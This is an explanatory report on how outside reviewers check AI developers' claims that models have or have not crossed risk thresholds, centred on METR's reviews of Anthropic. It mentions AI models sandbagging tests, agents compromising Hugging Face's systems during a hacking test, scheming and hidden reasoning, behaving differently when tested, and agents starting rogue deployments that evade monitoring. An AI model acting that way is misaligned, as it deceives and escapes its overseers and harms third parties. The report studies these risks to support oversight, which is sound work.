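# Independent Review of Claims That an AI Model Has or Has Not Crossed a Risk Threshold

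## Threshold decisions and the arguments that support them

A threshold decision is a finding that an AI model has or has not crossed a stated risk threshold, where the finding triggers or lifts an obligation. The thresholds mark abilities that could contribute to very large harms, such as helping a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. Today the companies that build the most capable models set most of these thresholds, run most of the tests, and decide whether their own models have crossed them.

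AI developers set out their risk thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies that also state what the developer will do when a model reaches a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. In most of them, the company describes a dangerous level of ability and tests whether the model has reached it. Frameworks began as voluntary promises. Anthropic's first one committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. As the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, laws in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on such frameworks, so a threshold decision can now also affect legal duties to report.

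### Who decides, and what follows

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model at the Critical threshold would open a new route with no ready precedent. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models need them even during development.

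To decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, OpenAI's staff run automated tests, each with a cutoff score set in advance, and send the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and deeper study, such as laboratory trials or outside testing. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the outcome. The determination reflects both the test scores and "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

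Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) normally gives the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and on any release that depends on it. They base these decisions on a risk report, a document arguing how much danger the company's models pose and why.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) puts unusual weight on the finding that a model has *not* crossed a threshold. Google deems a model acceptable for further development and release if it is below all the framework's capability levels, reasoning that such a model should lack the abilities needed for severe harm. Google requires a safety case, meaning a structured argument that a model is safe enough for its intended use, for a model that reaches a critical level but not for one below every level. Google concedes that its assessments "will often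 involve some level of subjective analysis".

A possible threshold crossing can slow a developer's work and increase its computing needs. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work that fell short of the new requirements. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reported a two-week pause in some training and a hold on its largest planned training run. It estimated that its new monitoring required roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models were using. OpenAI took these measures partly because of the threshold and partly in response to an incident in which its agents had compromised the systems of the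 AI company Hugging Face while running a hacking test.

On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient and released the model two days later, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

The evidence for that finding was fairly direct. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did well on that too, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. It is debatable whether these results cover "many" hardened systems, as the threshold's wording requires, but they show that the model can carry out such attacks.

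### Rule-out claims

A rule-out claim is a claim that a model has not reached a threshold because it lacks a dangerous capability. It is harder to support than a claim that the model has reached the threshold, because the usual evidence is a poor test result, and poor results have many causes besides poor ability. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

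Test theorists analyze such claims by examining the validity argument, which is the chain of reasoning and evidence that leads from a test result to a conclusion. Michael Kane, a theorist of educational measurement, treats validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, not of the test itself. An arithmetic exam may be good evidence that a pupil can add fractions but poor evidence that the pupil will become a good engineer. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this account to machine learning, including its practical corollary that a more general conclusion needs more extensive evidence.

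Kane divides the chain into four inferences, which *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* sets out for practitioners. *Scoring* goes from what the test-taker did to a number. *Generalisation* goes from the number to ability across similar tasks in a test setting. *Extrapolation* goes from ability in the test setting to ability in the real world. *Decision*, which some writers call implication, goes from real-world ability to what somebody should do about it. The name "generalisation" can mislead because, as *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out, machine-learning researchers use it for a property of a model, whereas Kane's term concerns whether a result would hold up in other test conditions.

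### An invented example

Suppose a developer sets a risk threshold of 50% on a test of 40 hacking exercises. Its model solves 12, or 30%, so the developer concludes that the model has not crossed the threshold.

The scoring inference assumes that 30% is a fair record of the model's performance. An automatic grader might have rejected working attacks because its designers did not foresee the methods used. The model might have refused some exercises on safety grounds, in which case the developer has counted refusals as evidence of inability. It might also have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's report on testing practice, lists refusals and sandbagging among the things a tester should rule out before believing a low score.

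The generalisation inference assumes that these 40 exercises, under these conditions, represent all the similar ones the developer could have set. If the exercises are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for 12 successes out of 40 is about 18% to 45%, which is still below the threshold. That interval accounts only for sampling error. It doesn't account for elicitation, which is the effort testers spend on prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training to bring out a model's full ability. With better tools, the same model might solve 22 of the 40, or 55%, which would reverse the conclusion.

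The Frontier Model Forum says elicitation should match what a realistic attacker could manage, with some room for techniques that appear after release. OpenAI tests versions of its models that rarely refuse, and still treats the results of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Developers do fall short of this standard. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

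The extrapolation inference rests on the assumption that skill at exercises tracks skill at real attacks. Hacking tests are often "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden token. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these puzzles reflect only limited aspects of real threats. They can understate the risk, because an attacker could pair the model with a second one that is strong where the first is weak. They can also overstate it, because they leave out obstacles that a real attacker would meet.

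Developers can shorten this step, but each method has a drawback. The cheapest is to show that a new model scores below an older one already judged safe, but this depends entirely on the older judgment being right. A bottleneck assessment tests a specific skill that experts believe an attacker would need to cause severe harm, and it doesn't work if the experts chose the wrong skill. In a threat simulation, people attempt a large part of an attack with and without the model's help, and the testers measure the difference. This comes closest to measuring how much the model would help a real attacker, but it takes the most time and money.

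The decision inference rests on the assumptions that 50% is the right place for the line and that a model below it needs no further protection. The test can provide very little evidence for either. In biology and chemistry, developers often base the line on human performance: if novices using the model stay well below expert level, developers treat the barrier as intact. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this assumes novices below expert level pose no unacceptable risk. The line also needs a margin, because a model can improve between tests. Google therefore sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google's staff judge that it is still far from the critical level and that its risks are acceptable, they may change the alert threshold. Such a change may often be sensible, but it is also when an outsider would most want to see the reasoning.

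The direction of an error matters as much as its size. If the 40 exercises had leaked into the model's training data, the score of 30% would overstate its ability, and the rule-out claim would be stronger. Leakage is a serious worry for a claim that a model *has* crossed, which is why OpenAI built its fresh test for Astra. Someone checking a rule-out claim should look first for anything that could have lowered the score.

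Each inference is also worth checking separately. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) applies Kane's four inferences to a price index for AI services built on benchmark scores. The extrapolation inference passed because the capability scale tracked two outside criteria. The scoring inference failed because six of the nine anchors that could be tested behaved differently for models released in different years, a pattern consistent with leaked questions. A reviewer who checked only whether the scale agreed with outside evidence would have missed the scoring problem.

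### Two errors and who pays for them

A developer can mistakenly declare a dangerous model safe or a safe model dangerous. A missed danger mostly harms the public, through attacks or accidents whose victims had no part in the decision. A false alarm affects the developer first, through delayed releases and computing power spent on safeguards, but it also affects customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's protections would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

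The Frontier Model Forum argues that developers may reasonably err towards caution, since missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running more tests. This seems right as far as it goes. But suspending a training run costs far more than an extra round of tests, and acting cautiously becomes more expensive as a model nears the threshold.

So the developer has an interest in the answer, because a false alarm would hurt it promptly, while most of the harm from a missed danger would fall on other people. Competition strengthens that interest. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and its current policy no longer commits it to meet its full recommendations for the industry on its own. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without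 similar safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully raise overall risk, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the clause narrower than Fortune (2025) suggested when it reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model once a competitor had.

None of this shows that developers slant their findings. OpenAI declared Astra Critical at considerable expense to itself, and a company whose model enabled a disaster would suffer for it. But a rule-out claim depends on judgment calls about elicitation, where the threshold lies, and the "totality" of the evidence, and an outsider who sees only the conclusion cannot tell whether the developer made those calls impartially or in its own interest.

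Company policy does not always require external review of doubtful cases. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research. The requirement does not apply if Anthropic concludes that the model falls short of the threshold, although a trust with a role in the company's governance can still ask for a review.

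### What a reviewer needs

Three tests apply to anyone who might check these arguments.

Expertise is the knowledge needed to find a mistake in the argument, and it has to cover both how AI models are tested and the danger in question. A virologist may not notice that a model was refusing to answer, and a machine-learning engineer may not know which step of a laboratory procedure beginners fail at.

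Access means being able to see and use whatever the check requires. This may include the model, a version of it that does not refuse, the test records, the unredacted reasoning and the staff who can explain it. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes rerunning a developer's tests from a methodology review, in which an outsider examines the methods and reasoning without running anything. A methodology review can expose a badly chosen test, but not errors that appear only when the test runs. In the invented example, a reviewer with only the documents could challenge the 50% line but would probably never find the faulty grader.

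Reviewers are independent if they can reach and publish an unwelcome conclusion without suffering for it. Anthropic's criteria exclude reviewers with a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and count against any team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. A developer's employees usually have the best access and often the most expertise, but they cannot be independent in this sense.

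The candidates are these:

- Private and nonprofit evaluators, such as METR, test models or examine a developer's reasoning, usually under an agreement with the developer.
- Government safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, bring public employees to the same work.
- Security-cleared agencies can compare a claim with secret information, which matters most for nuclear weapons, a subject that OpenAI says nobody can fully study outside a classified setting.
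- The European Union's scientific panel is a group of independent experts who advise the officials enforcing the Union's AI law.
- Expert advisory committees would question a developer's evidence much as outside specialists advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new medicines.
- Adversarial reviewers of safety cases would search a developer's written argument for defeaters, meaning specific reasons to doubt a step, which the developer must answer before the argument stands.

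## How METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated AI research

In 2026, METR twice examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating research. The fear is that a model that can do researchers' work could greatly speed up dangerous science, including the development of even more capable AI. In May, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found the company's evidence for it inadequate. In November, METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold that the company, in its public report, said it was close to but had not reached.

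### The argument about Claude Opus 4.6

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Pieced together from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Opus 4.6 does so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests can no longer show what it is unable to do. Researchers call such tests saturated.
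2. Anthropic therefore asked 16 of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. It reported that none of them thought so.
3. A model that cannot replace an entry-level researcher cannot fully automate AI research.
4. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, and the company treats it as an early proxy for the others. A model that cannot automate AI research is therefore unlikely to automate other dangerous fields.
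5. So the risk of a catastrophe from automated research, in any field, is very low.

Most claims that a model has not crossed a risk threshold rely on low test scores. Because the tests were saturated, Anthropic had to rely on the survey instead, and most of METR's objections concern the survey.

### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic published only a summary of the survey but showed METR the questions. The lowest possible answer to the most important question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if every respondent chose it, their estimates could have been anywhere from zero to just under 50%. METR graded this a significant issue and suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting respondents write in any percentage.

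Finer options would help only if staff could judge these things well, and METR doubted that they could. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a randomized trial it ran in early 2025, in which AI coding tools slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20%. METR considers the data from its follow-up experiment unreliable, so the trial is poor evidence about how much AI helps researchers now. But METR cited the trial as evidence that people are bad at reporting how AI affects their own work. It was especially sceptical that staff could estimate what better elicitation would bring out of a model they had barely used.

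The 16 answers became unanimous only after Anthropic contacted five respondents who had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic reported that these five had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had grown more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, and it rated the follow-up a minor issue.

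That grade looks lenient. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could remove worrying answers but not add any. If any of the other 11 had also misread the question, nobody would have found out.

One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", yet the risk report stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR thought the accurate statement was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one gave no direct answer. Its original review rated the miscount a significant issue. METR dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. It also dropped a minor complaint that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements. METR recommends that people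 read the original review.

The survey's wording was also slanted, which METR thought could nudge people towards low estimates. The title named ASL-4, Anthropic's label for the risk level in question, and the opening line described staff's answers as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR graded this problem minor. It gave the small sample the same grade, which seems right, because surveying 160 people would have made the count more precise but the answer no more informative.

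### From one survey to every field of research

Two further objections concern the later steps of the argument, and anyone could have raised them from the public report alone.

AI research could accelerate dangerously without being fully automated. METR describes a case in which AI systems do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse every result, while people decide only the overall direction of the research. AI progress could then become far faster, with much the same dangers as under full automation. METR graded this a significant issue. Of the five main claims METR listed from the report, it agreed with four and marked itself "uncertain" on the other, that a lack of full automation was enough to call the risk low.

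The claim about "any domain" rested partly on a step from AI research to other fields, which also lacked support. METR thought it likely that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, but Anthropic had offered no explicit argument for this. One could test it by comparing models with human experts in each field, running randomized trials of how much models help, or asking specialists to try automating their own work. METR did not look deeply into the question. It said it lacked the relevant expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons.

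### Why METR accepted the conclusion

METR graded each main claim on the rigour of the analysis and, where it applied, on how clearly Anthropic had presented the evidence. "Sufficient" means METR found no problems, or only minor ones unlikely to affect the report's key conclusion. A "significant issue" creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not change the key conclusion. A "critical issue" is severe enough that METR significantly disagrees with the key conclusion. METR recorded separately whether it agreed with each claim.

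METR did not grade any issue as critical, but this does not show that Anthropic's argument was mostly sound. The grade depends on whether METR ends up rejecting the conclusion, and METR had its own reasons for accepting it. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic on the original evidence alone. It would have asked for much more information and, if the answers had not satisfied it, would have called some of the issues critical. The same flaw can therefore earn a different grade depending on what else the reviewer knows.

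Most of METR's evidence came from outside the report. METR had measured the length of software tasks that Opus 4.6 and earlier Claude models could complete, and it had seen early results on another test, MirrorCode. The public had also been using Opus 4.6 for months, and no one had credibly reported it substantially automating any dangerous science. Anthropic's private material, including examples of the model's mistakes, supported the same conclusion but would not have been enough by itself.

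Months of uneventful public use are decent evidence that Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6, but much weaker evidence that it had a good way of deciding, because they can only come after a release. METR started the review on 6 March and delivered its final text on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered.

METR's own tests may soon be unable to fill such a gap. The METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) warns that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

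### The August report and the factor of two

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) came with an updated threshold for automated AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July, which has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect that its models' overall capabilities are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to AI research. The speed-up must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

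METR calls this an early warning threshold. It marks a pace of progress, so a company can cross it while its current models still pose little danger. It also covers the case METR raised in May, where research speeds up dramatically but people stay in charge of it.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by this time writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report on ai.rud.is, said that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low" but with noticeably less conviction than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

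*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's report with the fuller version that METR could read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the fuller version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used numbers from that version to calculate that, on one leading indicator, progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe this as roughly two than as below two.

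The public sentence was defensible. If the true figure was more likely to be below the central estimate than above it, the chance that it exceeded two was less than half. But most people would take "not yet" to mean something much firmer than "probably not", and the sentence would have been the same if the estimate had been 1.3. Similarly, in February, answers of "<50% chance" had become a statement that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR could find both problems only because it had the private documents.

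In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the early warning threshold by then. METR did not conclude that Anthropic had crossed it, but its assessment casts doubt on the company's public position that it had not.

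### How METR measured the acceleration

The November review came out of a much larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

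For its main published measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score devised by the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had gained on this index since October 2025 with how fast they had gained from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report these results:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
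| --- | --- |
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

A figure of 1.9 means that Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range comes from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. If so, the public data are consistent with both a near doubling and a much smaller change.

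Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR's access helped most in judging whether progress had sped up or had only jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the old pace before and after it. The scores of unreleased models, which outsiders working from public releases could not see, make that interpretation hard to defend. Adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9.

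METR based its overall judgment partly on evidence it could not publish. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full evidence would not have settled the matter. The team was not unanimous, and Brinsa reports that "about twice as fast" was the view of most members.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold

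Even a firm figure of 1.9 or 2 would not settle whether Anthropic's threshold had been crossed, because METR's measurement uses a different baseline. The threshold refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which Brinsa notes was relatively slow for Anthropic. If the company's best sustained pace had been 20% above its average for those months, an acceleration of 1.9 against the average would be only about 1.6 against the policy's baseline. But if AI was already speeding up research during 2025, METR's baseline is too fast and its ratio too low.

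The second condition concerns the cause of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026. On that estimate, if the pace had doubled, the other factors alone would have raised it to only 1.2 times the old rate. METR called this attribution substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

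Changes in training methods could instead explain the faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined several measures of progress across the industry and found that a separate, faster trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, best fit the data. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Such an advance could speed up progress without AI having done any of the research. This explanation fits Anthropic's case less well, since reasoning models were already common before October 2025.

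Anthropic's researchers gave a far higher figure for their own productivity in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. Their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, consistent with what it had written in May about asking staff.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, shows how both figures could be right. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If each had accounted for half of the earlier progress and compute kept growing at its old pace, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model weights the two equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, and tripling it takes nine times as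 much labour. Cotra starts from a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones. That is close to what the staff said, but Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and different assumptions would change it a lot, so the match doesn't give much support to either number.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That goes further than METR's published verdict on the July models, and Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted study, presents it as a personal opinion. Anthropic had changed its own position since August, telling investors in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

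Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and a co-founder, responded to the study on X. In the post, which Brinsa quotes from an Associated Press story, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR reported this reasoning without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

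## The case for independent evaluators outside government

METR found the weak points in Anthropic's claims because its staff understood the tests, could read the private documents, and did not work for Anthropic. Supporters of third-party evaluators want organisations like METR to do the same for every leading developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that publishing more information would not be enough, because many safety details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Someone therefore has to examine them on the public's behalf, and they argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess themselves.

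Brundage and colleagues also doubt that governments alone will have the expertise, staff and agility for the job. Private evaluators can work fast. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. Private evaluators can also compare models across companies. Each developer tests its models with its own tools and prompts, so different developers' scores may not be comparable. METR has evaluated models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which was not involved in the evaluation of its models.

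The final argument is that evaluators outside government can be independent of the state. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence. A government might be a customer of the company it is judging, or might want its own country's developers to win.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, a company that tests whether AI models deceive their developers. They have an interest in the proposal, though that doesn't make its arguments wrong.

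### Three ways to check a developer

Evaluators can run their own tests, whose results don't depend on the developer's questions or graders. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, outside testing included the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that biosecurity testers used the model with and without its safety measures, which makes it harder to mistake a refusal for inability. Some other testers could read the model's written reasoning and look for signs of sandbagging.

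In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download and retrain. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI retrained the model to be dangerous in biology and hacking, then checked whether it reached the High threshold. Few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment and skill to repeat that experiment, so before the release OpenAI used a methodology review, which involves no outside testing. It gave METR and other reviewers a draft of its methods, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on another model, and asked for recommendations.

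OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that concerned elicitation or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

Two of METR's urgent requests concerned ProtocolQA, a test that involves finding errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so a rule-out claim for gpt-oss could depend heavily on this one test. METR asked for more checks on the test's reliability, and OpenAI reran its models on a corrected version because the earlier one had overstated their performance. METR also wanted OpenAI to train gpt-oss on material closer to the test, so OpenAI added laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to the training data. At METR's request, OpenAI also reported how often the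 model refused to answer and stated what resources it assumed an attacker would have.

OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counted eight, plus one that it considered partly addressed, which asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not reveal them or the reasoning behind them. The review therefore improved the evidence about what the model could do, but outsiders still could not check how OpenAI got from that evidence to its threshold decision. METR was not asked to judge whether OpenAI had set the threshold in the right place, or whether releasing the model was wise.

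An embedded evaluator works inside the company being evaluated. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems and reports that it found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. An evaluator with access only to the model could not have done this work, because the monitoring existed only inside Anthropic.

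### What an audit lets a reader conclude

An outside review can range from a few days with some documents to months inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What a reader can conclude | What the reader must still take on trust | Recommended use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mainly how a particular AI system behaves | Much of the information the company supplied | Baseline for all frontier developers now |
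| AAL-2 | More about risks across the whole company | Some of the company's statements, but fewer | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | More again, with fewer untested assumptions | That the company has not seriously deceived the auditors | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditors in any way that matters | The auditors' own competence and honesty | Not yet feasible |

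In January 2026, AAL-1 was described as the peak of current practice. METR's study of Anthropic that autumn went further in some respects, but it relied on the company's records and testimony, so it could not rule out deception.

The levels describe the strength of the audit rather than the safety of the company, so a developer could receive a damning report at AAL-2. Findings can become misleading within days or weeks, so the authors want each audit to state its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

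### Apollo's test of stated claims

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 30 September, proposes that developers make definite safety claims and that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify them. A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

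1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests, including attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

Claims like these are specific enough to be proved wrong, though an outsider would have to test them in different ways. One confirmed attempt would refute the claim that the model never tried, but no number of clean records could prove it. The value of a clean record depends on the claim about detection, because if a model can hide its reasoning, the record shows little more than that the model was never caught. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that competition may push developers towards models whose reasoning people cannot read,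 which would weaken both claims.

The claim about training requires different evidence. Apollo Research wants third parties to conduct "training-run assessments", which examine intermediate versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used to train it, and how the developer responded to warning signs. A test of the finished model could miss bad behavior that the model might have learned to hide during training.

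Checking a developer's claims may miss the most important danger if the developer has made no claim about it. Apollo reduces this problem by specifying the four claims itself, but they cover only subversion, not whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer could state a rule-out claim about biology in the same falsifiable form, giving the test, the elicitation and the score that would prove it wrong. That was impossible for gpt-oss because OpenAI did not disclose its criteria.

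### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's largest exercise covering more than one developer started from METR's own question instead of a company's claims. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

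Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which private information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval.

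METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity: what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might try, and whether they could succeed despite the safeguards. It concluded that agents at the time plausibly had all three needed to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find and stop it. METR expected that robustness to grow substantially within months and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

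Because METR had inside access to four companies, it could draw a conclusion about the industry that no developer could have reached from its own records. But METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, so readers learn that there was a risk but not which company handled it worst. This omission loses much of the benefit that comparing companies is supposed to offer.

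METR was frank about the other compromises. A company could withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved private information for the report, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR was fairly slow to contest redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It said its need for good working relationships influenced these choices. METR still stands by its conclusions, and it wants clearer disclosure standards for future assessments.

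### Why companies pledged to embed evaluators

The incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems made the limits of testing finished models clear. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also cannot show whether a company's internal controls work, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

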